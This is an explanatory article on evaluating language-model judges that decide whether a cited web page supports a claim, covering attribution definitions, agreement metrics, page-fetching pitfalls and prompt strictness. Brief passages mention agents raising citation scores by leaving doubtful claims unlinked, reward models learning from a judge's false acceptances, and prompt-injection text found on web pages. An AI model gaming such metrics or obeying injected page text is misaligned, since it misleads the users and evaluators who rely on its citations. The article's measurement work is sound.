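# Using a language model to judge whether a web page supports a claim: accuracy, cost and bias

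## What it means for a page to support a claim, and how a judge is scored

AI systems that search the web and write up what they find usually attach links to their sentences. A link is only useful if the page supports the sentence, and people can check only a small share of these links by hand. Many researchers and companies therefore give the sentence and the page's text to another language model, which judges whether the page supports the sentence.

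One such check comes from the 2024 edition of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. A system answering a question about Taylor Swift's age and relationships wrote that her relationship with John Mayer inspired the song "Dear John", and cited a timeline from Business Insider. According to the timeline, a heartbroken Swift wrote the song about the break-up. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the label "Full Support", as did the human assessor. The same passage in the timeline mentions that Swift refuses to admit the song is about Mayer. That leaves some doubt about the song, but the verdict concerns only what a reader could conclude from the page.

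A claim is a statement that a person can check on its own, usually a sentence or part of one. A pair is a claim and the text of one page cited for it. The judge is the language model that gives a verdict on each pair. It is scored against human labels, which are human annotators' verdicts on the same pairs.

### The "according to this page" test

Most work in this area uses the definition of "attributable to identified sources" from Google Research's *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s, understood as of a date t, is attributable to a source text P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s". The date matters because a statement such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true in some years and false in others.

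Their main example is also about Harrison. P is a Wikipedia paragraph with his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The statement s is that he was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph doesn't give his age at the release, but a reader can work it out from the two dates, so the pair passes. Support in this sense includes what follows from the page as well as what is written there word for word. The sentence "He was 25 years old" would not qualify for the test on its own, because a reader can't tell who "he" is or what time the sentence refers to.

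Rashkin and colleagues wanted annotators to apply the test strictly. Every part of the statement has to follow from the source, without added assumptions. A statement fails if it is misleadingly worded, drops important context or changes a small detail. Other researchers add a middle grade for partial support, and this changes the scores.

Annotators can disagree even under the strict version of the definition, because no actual annotator is a generic hearer. Suppose a page lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim means the theatrical versions. Rashkin and colleagues offer this as a case on which careful people may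 differ, and rewording the definition seems unlikely to remove all such cases.

### Truth, relevance and the quality of the source

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within a day. The claim that Germain won the contest, paired with his own page, passes the "according to" test. The claim is false, but a judge that returned "not supported" for that reason would be wrong, because its task is to decide whether the page supports the claim.

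The opposite case, a true claim with a page that does not support it, is common. The startup Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, on factual questions with known answers. According to Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own model checked each claim against the cited text. Of 1,609 overviews, 91% had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. The remaining 52% had the right answer but made at least one claim that the cited text did not support.

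Some evaluations require both verdicts and keep them separate. The prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written research reports, requires one status for the citation and another for the fact. Only the sources that the report cited count towards the citation's status, while any available evidence counts towards the fact's. A citation can therefore fail even if another source shows that the claim is true.

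Relevance is easy to confuse with support because a page on the right subject looks like a good citation at a glance. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, with a link to an OpenStax calculus textbook. The page is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so it does not support the claim. A judge that mostly matches topics will miss the difference between "finite" and "infinite".

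A reliable source can also fail to support a claim. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's overview said there was no record of his induction but linked to the organization's own website, which lists him among its 165 inductees (*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article republished by the Miami Herald in 2026). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) rated the credibility of the cited websites and separately had a model judge 98,020 claims from the overviews. It found that source quality and support were largely independent.

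Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality out of their definition and proposed to measure them separately. A judge can decide whether a page supports a claim from the text it is given, whereas deciding whether the claim is true requires further evidence and judgments about that evidence. Readers mostly care about truth, however, and a claim that passes can still be false if the page is wrong.

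### From entailment models to prompted models

Automatic support checking predates today's chat models. From about 2018, researchers on fact verification built systems that retrieved evidence for a claim and classified how the evidence related to it. Their models overlapped with those for textual entailment, also called natural language inference, which is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. After Rashkin and colleagues wrote their test for human annotators, the natural way to automate it was to use an entailment model to check whether the claim follows from the source. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, describe this as the usual method and note that it generally skips rewriting the claim so that it makes sense out of context.

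The alternative is to describe the task in plain words to a general-purpose language model. Xing and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 fact-checked claims. They had models write explanations with citations, removed the citation marks for one piece of evidence, and asked people, entailment models and language models to find the sentences where the marks belonged. The language models came closer to the human choices. Restoring citation marks differs somewhat from judging a single pair, so the result is indirect evidence about judges, but it fits the field's move toward general-purpose language models. In their prompt for GPT-4o, Thakur and colleagues suggested using a test originally meant for human annotators, which asks whether it is accurate to put "according to the citation ..." in front of the statement.

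Trained models have not disappeared. Several groups still build dedicated checkers, small models trained only to decide whether a text supports a claim.

### Who uses the verdicts

The largest group of users of these judges may be the makers of benchmarks for research agents, systems that search at length and then write a report with citations. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 such benchmarks, most of which rely on a model as judge. Two recurring scores are citation recall, the share of a report's claims that the cited sources support, and citation precision, the share of cited sources that support the claim they are attached to. A report that cites little can have high precision and poor recall.

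Such scores depend heavily on which claims are included in the denominator. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a benchmark on how well agents revise their reports, fetches the cited pages and has a judge label each claim as supported, contradicted or insufficient. It reports the supported share both among claims that carry a link and among all claims in the report. An agent can raise the first score by leaving its doubtful claims without links.

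Auditors of AI search use the same method on products they do not control, and their results can differ widely. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of the claims in Google's overviews were unsupported. Oumi audited the same product a few weeks earlier and found that about a third were. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in how the audits were set up. Oumi asked difficult factual questions and gave its judge only the snippets that the overviews linked to, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches and gave their judge the full text of the cited pages.

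A judge can also act as a filter, removing citations before any reader sees them, or as a source of reward in training. Leung and colleagues trace the training use to 2022, when Menick and colleagues built a model that scored whether a quoted passage supported a claim and used its yes-or-no output as the reward. In training, the direction of the judge's errors matters a great deal, because the model will learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

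### Scoring a judge

Anyone who uses a judge for a benchmark, a filter or a reward needs to know how good it is, and they usually find out by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Assuming for now that the labels are correct, the judge can make two kinds of error. It can fail a supported pair, which is a false rejection, or pass an unsupported pair, which is a false acceptance. Sensitivity is the share of supported pairs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unsupported pairs that it fails.

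A hypothetical judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 evaluates 1,000 pairs, of which 800 are supported. It accepts 720 of the supported pairs and wrongly rejects 80. It rejects 160 of the 200 unsupported pairs and wrongly accepts 40. Its verdict matches the label on 880 pairs, or 88%. The table shows the same judge's results on this set and on two others that differ only in how many pairs are supported.

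| | 800 supported | 950 supported | 200 supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported pairs, passed | 720 | 855 | 180 |
| Supported pairs, failed (false rejections) | 80 | 95 | 20 |
| Unsupported pairs, failed | 160 | 40 | 640 |
| Unsupported pairs, passed (false acceptances) | 40 | 10 | 160 |
| Pass rate | 76.0% | 86.5% | 34.0% |
| Agreement with the labels | 88.0% | 89.5% | 82.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
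| F1, supported class | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| F1, unsupported class | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Macro F1 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Rejections that are wrong | 80 of 240 | 95 of 135 | 20 of 660 |
| Acceptances that are wrong | 40 of 760 | 10 of 865 | 160 of 340 |

The pass rate is the share of all pairs that the judge labels supported, whether or not the label is correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class. For the supported class, precision is the share of pairs labeled supported that actually are supported (720 of 760), and recall is the same as sensitivity. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

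Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. In the set with 800 supported pairs, 80% of pairs are labeled as supported and the judge passes 76%. Two raters who gave verdicts at random in these proportions would both pass a pair 60.8% of the time (0.80 × 0.76) and both fail it 4.8% of the time (0.20 × 0.24), so they would agree 65.6% of the time. The judge agrees with the labels on 88% of pairs. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65.

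With 950 supported pairs, agreement goes up slightly, to 89.5%, while kappa falls to 0.39, because chance alone would now give 83%. The judge itself has not changed. What has changed is that unsupported pairs have become rare, so most of its rejections now fall on good citations: 95 of 135 are wrong. Someone who used it as a filter would delete 95 good citations in order to get rid of 40 bad ones. Meanwhile a "judge" that simply passed every pair would agree with the labels 95% of the time and catch nothing, with a kappa of zero. **An agreement figure therefore says little unless the share of supported pairs comes with it.**

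Statisticians have known for decades that kappa can be low even when agreement is high, and some regard this as a defect. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomized individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials randomized individuals. The raters' agreement was 0.842, but their kappa was only 0.042. Zec and colleagues recommend using Gwet's AC1 instead, which was 0.881 for the same ratings. This advice looks doubtful for support judges. On the invented judge, AC1 rises from 0.82 to 0.87 between the set with 800 supported pairs and the set with 950, even though the rejections go from mostly right to mostly wrong. The fall in kappa is a useful warning if the judge is meant to find rare bad citations.

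*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends the average of sensitivity and specificity, called balanced accuracy. Each is calculated from one class only, so neither they nor their average depends on the mix of pairs. For the invented judge, balanced accuracy is 0.85 in all three columns. In one of the paper's cases, from safety testing, two judges looked for violations that made up 8.3% of the sample. The first found 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the second found 57% and cleared 92%. The second has the higher plain accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, although it misses almost half of the violations. The first has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, against 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. Balanced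 accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which will not suit every filter, so it is better to see sensitivity and specificity separately.

Collot and colleagues also show how a judge's errors distort a measured pass rate. If x is the true share of supported pairs, the measured rate is sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x). For the invented judge, this is 0.2 + 0.7x, so two AI systems whose true rates are 10 points apart will appear 7 points apart. This judge's measured rate is too low when more than two thirds of the pairs are supported and too high when fewer are. Solving the formula for x gives a way to correct the measured rate. Leung and colleagues call the gap between the judge's pass rate and the labels' pass rate "drift" and read it as a sign of leniency or strictness. That reading needs some care, since the same judge has a drift of −4 points in the first column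 of the table and +14 in the last.

This matters because test sets differ widely in the share of claims that are supported. In the set that Thakur and colleagues had people label from scratch, 2,752 of 6,742 pairs (41%) had full support. In the overviews that Xu and colleagues studied, the judge passed 89% of claims. Leung and colleagues filled their benchmark with deliberate errors, so only 18.4% of its pairs are supported. The eight judges they tested had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75 for the supported class. Those scores are well below the 0.92 in the first column, but the invented judge would score only 0.67 on a set where a fifth of the pairs are supported.

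The mix of labels can affect measured accuracy within a single study too. Xu and colleagues checked their judge on 100 verdicts, 20 for each of the five labels it could give, and found 98 correct. Both errors were among the labels for supported claims, which are by far the most common in practice, so accuracy drops to 95.6% after weighting by how often each label occurs.

Sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of supported and unsupported pairs changes, but not when the pairs get harder. Many of the unsupported claims in the benchmark by Leung and colleagues were made by careful edits, such as replacing "infinite" with "finite". In Google's overviews, the most common failure was a fact that none of the cited pages mentioned. A judge could well have a different specificity on each kind of claim, so a figure from one should not be applied to the other without checking it on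 a fresh sample of labeled pairs.

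## What the judge is given: the claim and the text of the page

A program prepares the claim and the text that the judge reads. It finds the sentences that carry links, downloads the linked pages, strips out menus and code, and often cuts what remains to a fixed length. If one of these steps goes wrong, the judge may give a correct verdict on the wrong text, which will look like a bad citation in the results.

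The pipeline that Leung and colleagues used for their benchmark comes from *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), for which 14 language models wrote research reports with links. It runs three checks on each pair of claim and page. "Link Works" tests whether the address returns accessible content. "Relevant Content" uses a language model to judge whether the page is on the same topic as the claim. "Fact Check" uses a model to judge whether the page supports the facts in the claim, and fails any claim that the page contradicts, omits or leaves uncertain. For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of pairs passed the fact check. Some of the fact-check failures may be due to how the pairs were prepared.

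### Finding the claim and its link

The reports are in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. The parser uses fixed rules rather than a language model. It removes code blocks and recognizes footnotes, numbered references and inline links. It also expands a range such as "1–3" into three references and splits the text into sentences.

Sentences without a link are harder to judge because writers often put a single link at the end of a paragraph. Onweller and colleagues apply that link to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. If one of those sentences was a general introduction or came from somewhere else, the judge compares it with a page the writer never meant to cite for it, and a correct "not supported" verdict counts against the report.

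*DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, is more cautious. Its prompt tells a language model to look for a citation in the same sentence, then in the same paragraph, then in an earlier section, and not to assume that a nearby citation covers a claim unless it clearly does. This caution avoids some unfair rejections but leaves more claims without a source. People have the same difficulty, and the annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) remind annotators that a sentence's citation may be in an earlier paragraph or in a reference list at the end.

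How the claim is extracted can also affect comparisons between models. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ten search models to 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums. Anthropic and Google return each citation with a block of one or two sentences. For models from OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took a two-sentence window around each citation mark, which they note will not miss the cited claim but can include a neighboring sentence that came from another source. Their judge classified 12% of citations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% of those from GPT-5 as misrepresenting the page. The researchers attribute most of the variation in quality to differences between providers, but the extraction method also differed by provider and could account for part of that gap.

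### Making the claim readable and splitting it

A sentence such as "It grew by 12% that year" means little outside its paragraph. The parser in the worked example removes only the citation marks, and the judge does not see the rest of the report. If the page covers several companies, the judge has to guess which one "it" refers to. A lenient judge may pick whichever company fits the claim, while a strict one may fail a good citation.

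In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, a language model extracts the claims from one section of a report, using the full report to work out what words like "it" refer to. The model may name the wrong company or drop a condition, and the judge then assesses a claim that the report doesn't make.

Another option is to leave the claim as it is and show the judge more of its context. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this on seven labeled datasets. Adding the user's question or the full answer did not improve GPT-3.5's verdicts and sometimes made them worse. When shown the question, the model tended to reject supported claims because the evidence didn't quite answer the question. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but rewriting the claim still looks safer.

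Compound sentences need splitting as well. The prompt in *DEER* includes the example "Most perovskites are unstable, but our new material is stable", with a citation mark after "unstable". The correct output is two claims, and only the first has a source. If the sentence were kept whole, the judge would check both halves against that source. The source is unlikely to mention the new material, so the whole claim would probably fail.

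Splitting also changes the score. If a sentence contains five facts and the page supports four of them, the support rate is 0% when the sentence is judged whole and 80% when it is split into five claims. This makes it hard to compare benchmarks that split sentences differently. Splitting too finely can also lose the connection between facts. If "sales fell because of the strike" becomes "sales fell" and "there was a strike", both parts can pass on a page that never links the two.

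### Fetching the page

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ten models on one set of research questions and found that between 5% and 18% of their links did not resolve. The paper classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. Between 3% and 13% of all links were classed as invented, and the other dead links were to pages that had existed but since gone offline. An invented link is an error in the report, but a page that has gone offline may well have supported the claim when the model cited it.

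A refused request doesn't mean a link is dead, because many sites answer automated requests with the error code 403 ("forbidden") but show the page to ordinary visitors. In a second experiment by Rao and colleagues, 7% to 17% of links, depending on the model, were refused this way, mostly by academic publishers. When the researchers tried such links in an automated browser, 99.7% were live. "Link Works" still scores a blocked journal article as zero, the same as an invented address. Reddit, which aggressively limits automated checks, supplied 18% of GPT-5.1's links. Treating all of those as dead would have raised the model's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

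Excluding pages that fail to load is fairer, but the remaining pairs are no longer a random sample. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58% of 396,670 addresses, mainly because of bot blocking, pages that depend on scripts, and PDFs. The share of sources that were forums and question-and-answer sites fell from 16.6% to 8.6%. The researchers regard their failure rates as lower bounds because the missing sites are the most problematic. That is plausible for their measure of whether a source suits the question, but less clear for whether it supports the claim, since a forum post can do that as well as any other page.

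### Pages that load without the article

The link check used by Leung and colleagues passes any address that returns the status code 200 ("OK"), which means that the server handled the request successfully. But *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) found that 20.9% of pages with this status lacked their main content when downloaded without running scripts, though a closer review of a sample suggests that the true figure is somewhat lower. The responses included bot checks, cookie notices, the site's home page, and empty frames that a script would have filled in. A judge that receives only a menu and the word "Loading" will correctly find that the text does not support the claim, even if the missing article does.

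Zhang also measured the effect on verdicts, using a set of AI answers from 2023 that came with the passages supporting them. A language model judged whether the current version of each page still supported its claim. Among 1,254 pairs of claim and page whose original passage had supported the claim, 274 (21.9%) appeared to have lost their support. But in 217 of those 274 pairs, the text retrieved from the page did not contain the article. Excluding all pairs with this problem lowered the rate to 5.8%. The remaining 57 cases include pages that had changed since 2023, and perhaps a few errors by the judge.

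Counting unusable responses as pages can distort a ranking of systems. Two of the systems in that set worked the same way, except that one took its sources from Google and the other from a fixed collection of web pages called Sphere. When every HTTP 200 response counted as a page, 16.5% of the Google system's claims and 33.3% of the Sphere system's appeared to have lost support. Removing the unusable responses reduced the figures to 5.3% and 6.2%. The corrected figures rest on few cases, but nearly all of the apparent difference came from which pages would load.

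An automated browser that runs the scripts recovers many of these pages, at a median of 19.7 seconds per page against 1.6 for a simple download. It also fails on some pages, including some that the simple download handles well. Zhang found that three simple tests catch 86% of the unusable responses, while wrongly flagging about 6% of the good ones. The tests flag a response that has fewer than 930 characters of text, redirects to the home page, or resembles what the site returns for a made-up address. Using the browser only on flagged pages yielded as much usable text as using it on every page, in less than a third of the time.

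Some prompts tell the judge how to handle pages that failed to download. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* instructs it to answer "insufficient" if the text is only a "page not found" message, and *CompareDR* specifies that a failed download is not a contradiction. These instructions keep the judge from marking a claim as misquoted when the page could not be opened. But an "insufficient" verdict still lowers the share of supported claims, so it is better to count failed downloads separately, before the judge sees them. Saving the text when the research agent reads it would also solve the problem of pages that change later.

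### Extracting the text and cutting it to length

Once the page has loaded, another program turns it into plain text, often losing the structure of tables. A table of countries and years can become a run of numbers with no rows or columns, so the text includes the figure in the claim but nothing connects it to the right country. PDFs have the same problem, and *CompareDR* does not let its judge rely on unverified PDF tables or formulas alone to establish exact arithmetic. Pages may also contain text addressed to the model that reads them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found such text on about 9,700 pages in a sample of 1.2 billion URLs.

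Long pages are often cut short. Onweller and colleagues keep 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the relevance check but give no limit for the fact check. The opening of a page is usually enough to identify its topic, but the sentence that supports a claim can be anywhere. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that keeping only a fixed length from the start of a text inflates the share of claims judged unsupported severalfold.

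Onweller and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 could make 150 tool calls instead of 2, its fact-check score fell from 79% to 17%, while its links kept working and stayed relevant. They suggest that the model was overloaded with information, but lost text might also help explain the fall. If deeper searches led to pages that were longer or harder to extract, some of the fall would come from text lost in the pipeline, and checking whether the links worked and were relevant would not reveal it.

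The simplest remedy is to give the judge the whole page, which costs more. For models that can't take that much text, Goo and colleagues use sliding windows of 600 characters. Each window starts 300 characters after the previous one, so any passage of up to 300 characters fits entirely within at least one window. The judge reads each window separately, and the claim passes if any window supports it.

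A page of 30,000 characters produces 99 windows, which gives the judge 99 chances to accept an unsupported claim. If it wrongly accepted 1% of windows and these errors were independent, it would pass 63% of unsupported claims on pages of that length (1 − 0.99⁹⁹). Real errors tend to cluster, so the effect should be smaller, but a judge that works well on single passages can still accept too many unsupported claims on long pages. It may also accept a claim because one window repeats a rumor, if the correction comes several paragraphs later. Windows also miss support that depends on two distant parts of the page, such as a date of birth at the top and an album's release date near the end.

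Very small pieces can also split up the evidence for a claim. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one sentence names Alberic III and later sentences describe a family relationship, so no single sentence supports the claim. In the paper's experiment, four models cited pieces of different lengths, with the total amount of cited text kept about the same. Citation quality was usually best at four to eight sentences per piece. The experiment tested models that write citations, not judges, but it suggests that a single sentence would be too short for a judge as well.

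Passage retrieval is cheaper than windows because the judge reads only the few passages that a search method ranks as the best matches for the claim. Goo and colleagues tested BM25, a standard ranking formula based on shared words, on 1,375 answers about research papers for which people had marked the supporting passage. The marked passage ranked first in 69% of cases and in the top five in 87%, so a judge that read only the top five would have missed it about one time in eight. BM25 did much worse when the answer and the passage had few words in common. It also cannot tell support from contradiction, because a passage that refutes a claim uses much the same words as one that confirms it, so the judge is still needed for the verdict.

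### One page at a time or all together

Many sentences have several links. The worked example pairs the sentence with each link separately, so a sentence with three links gets three verdicts, each on whether that page alone supports the whole sentence. The judge's prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, includes a case where this goes wrong. The claim is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. One source gives the launch year and the other gives the amount. Both citations fail a strict yes-or-no test when judged separately, even though together they support the whole claim.

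Judging all the pages together fixes this but doesn't show which page supports the claim, so a report could add a useless link to every good one without being penalized. The evaluation that Wang and colleagues use therefore judges the sources both together and separately. For recall, the judge decides whether all the cited pieces together support the statement. For precision, it checks only whether each piece contains relevant information, so a source that supports half of the claim is not penalized. *Dr.Credit* also applies its prompt to sources together and separately, with a grade for partial support.

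Joint judging needs care, because a reader can combine two pages in ways that neither justifies. If one page gives a company's revenue for 2024 and another for 2025, a claim about growth follows only if both figures measure the same thing. *CompareDR* accepts joint evidence but tells the judge not to fill in missing premises.

The judge could also read pages that the system found but did not cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a noticeable share of claims had support only in such pages. These claims are unsupported for a reader, who has only the links. A developer checking whether the model makes things up would consider them a different and milder problem than invented claims, but a judge given only the cited pages can't tell them apart.

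### When annotators and the judge read different text

Human labels are a fair standard for a judge only if the annotators read the same text as the judge. In many of the datasets that Li and colleagues combined, annotators had seen the whole web page and copied out a passage, while the model received only the passage. The researchers attributed about 26.8% of 321 wrong verdicts by GPT-3.5 to this mismatch, counting the 15.6% in which the passage was ambiguous or lacked needed information and the 11.2% in which the label did not seem to fit the passage. Most of the other errors came from overlooked details or faulty inferences.

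Li and colleagues' own examples make the 26.8% look less reliable. One claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the passage, by 2026 Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". The annotators accepted the pair and GPT-3.5 rejected it. Li and colleagues conclude that the passage can't justify the label but that the full page perhaps could. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so a reader who takes "the finals" to mean the World Cup can confirm the claim from the passage, and the model seems to have been wrong. In another example, the claim is that Kellie Pickler won a season of *Dancing with the Stars*, and the passage names the winner only as "Pickler". The annotators rejected this pair, although the full page would presumably have made clear which Pickler won.

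The percentage also describes a selected group of errors. The researchers took up to 50 errors from each of the seven datasets, and for four datasets they chose equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections. The percentage shows that mismatched text is a common cause of disagreement, but it can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong or how often the problem occurs in practice.

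With live pages, the annotator and the judge can easily end up seeing different text. An annotator who opens the link in a browser sees the tables and the full article, while the judge may have only the first part of a poor extraction. The judge will then seem too strict when compared with that annotator's labels. Giving annotators exactly the text that the judge received makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether the page was extracted well. Checking that requires opening a sample of the pages in an ordinary browser. Zhang did this to check an automated browser, which had missed content on 3 of 47 pages.

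## How instructions and thresholds make a judge strict or lenient

Two judges can return different verdicts on the same claim and page because one is stricter about what counts as support. The wording of the question, the choice of labels and the score needed to pass all affect how strict a judge is, and therefore the share of claims it marks as supported.

### The wording of the question

In the TREC prompt that Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o, "Full Support" means that "All of the information in the statement is supported in the citation." Wang and colleagues define their top label as "Most information in the statement is supported by or extracted from the snippet." A sentence that the page mostly but not entirely supports would get "Partial Support" under the TREC definition, but could apparently get "Fully supported" under Wang and colleagues' definition. However, their prompt also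 reserves the label for statements "almost identical" to parts of the snippet, which would exclude most paraphrases. The prompt doesn't explain how the two conditions fit together, which leaves the interpretation to each model.

Instructions also differ in how much inference they allow. *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in AI-written medical answers, told its annotators to give full support only if the source explicitly backs all the key terms. A citation may get only partial support if the article discusses a class of treatments and the statement names one treatment in that class. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026), which checked AI answers that cite videos, used a more generous prompt. It told judges to accept claims that accurately summarize the source or follow logically from it (its example is "Walking + Woods = Hiking"),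 but not to accept specific details, such as numbers or colors, that the source lacks.

Differences in a judge's instructions change its verdicts. Goo and colleagues tested two prompts on AttrScore-3B, a dedicated checker with 3 billion parameters, against 802 human labels. One prompt gave a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.48, and the other gave 0.87 and 0.72. They kept the more lenient prompt because they thought it worse to throw out a good citation than to review an extra one. In a test on safety verdicts, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced strict threshold language in the rubric with lenient language. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and at least 99% of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe".

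A longer prompt can make a judge stricter even if nobody intends it. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models compare 600 answers to difficult exam questions with the correct answers. The prompt was either a bare instruction, a version with some guidance, or a long version with rules, steps and examples. Accuracy barely changed between the bare and the long prompt, but the share of errors that were false acceptances fell from 81% to 52%. At the judges' average accuracy of 96.5%, or about 21 errors in 600 answers, false acceptances fell from roughly 17 to 11 and false rejections rose from roughly 4 to 10.

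The choice of model mattered even more. On items where nearly all the judges agreed, three models made only false rejections, while Gemini 3.7 Flash made only false acceptances. These figures may not apply to judging web pages, since comparing an answer with a reference is a simpler task. The verdicts treated as correct also came mostly from the judges' own consensus, which makes them look more accurate than they are.

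A judge's verdicts also depend on which text it is instructed to split into parts. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges answers that contained only half of what a reference answer contained, and counted "partially supported" as the correct label. GPT-4.1 gave that label to only 16% of these answers when prompted to split each answer into claims and check them against the reference. It gave the label to 87% of the same answers when prompted to split the reference instead and look for each part in the answer.

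To check a citation, the judge should split the claim into parts and compare each part with the whole page, which is the opposite of the method that did best here. A sentence doesn't have to repeat everything on the page it cites, so a reused grading prompt that rewards completeness will fail good citations for leaving things out.

### Partial support in a yes-or-no verdict

Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, give a typical case of partial support. An AI answer stated that the most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, which is in the Southern Ocean off the coast of Tasmania. The cited page confirms that the island is the most humid place but doesn't give its location. A person rated this "partial support", but a judge that can only answer yes or no has to pass or fail the whole sentence.

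Partial support is common enough that this choice can completely change a result. The table uses verdicts on the 6,742 TREC pairs that people labeled from scratch. Thakur and colleagues count partial support as half.

| Partial support counts as | Supported, human labels | Supported, GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a failure | 41% | 46% | 5 points |
| half | 53% | 64% | 11 points |
| a pass | 65% | 82% | 17 points |

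How partial support is counted also affects how good the judge looks. GPT-4o looks close to the annotators when partial support counts as a fail and far too lenient when it counts as a pass, although its verdicts are the same in every row. It chose "No Support" about half as often as the annotators did, which affects the rate only when partial support gets at least some credit.

In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, partial support was the largest category for two of the three models. A judge rated 41.2% of DeepSeek-V4's citations as supporting the claim, 45.8% as supporting part of it, and 13.1% as being to the wrong paper. Counting partial support as support raises the model's support rate from 41% to 87%, but doesn't change the ranking of the three models. The judge read only titles and abstracts, which may have inflated the partial-support category, because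 the full papers could contain the missing details.

Benchmarks differ on whether they count an overstated claim as supported. *InsightRAG* (2026), a system for writing scientific surveys, reports a single "Supported" rate that combines full and partial support, and its definition of partial support includes claims that overstate the cited paper. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello count overstated claims as unsupported. If a writer claims that a drug reduces pain but cites a paper reporting only that it may, the citation would raise the support rate in the first study and lower it in the second.

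Splitting compound sentences removes cases like Macquarie Island, since the humidity and the location become separate claims. It doesn't help with the drug claim, which overstates a single fact. It seems best to let the judge use the middle label, because the researcher can then report the rate with those cases counted either way. A study that asks only for yes or no can't recover the distinction later. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which tests models on citations in US court documents, uses a yes-or-no label and lists the loss of finer distinctions among its limitations.

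### A silent page and a page that contradicts the claim

Suppose the claim is that a school was founded in 1920. A page that gives the year as 1850 contradicts the claim, and a page that mentions only that the school is in Paris and offers art programs doesn't address it. Neither page supports the claim, but the two problems need different fixes. If the page doesn't address the claim, the claim may well be true and need only a better source, whereas a contradiction means that the writer misread the page or that either the page or the claim is wrong.

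The example comes from a judge prompt in *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026). They had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims against Wikipedia and other sites. For a sample of articles by GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted, and 30.5% with insufficient evidence. With only two labels, nearly a third of the claims would have failed, and many readers would conclude that the model was wrong a third of the time.

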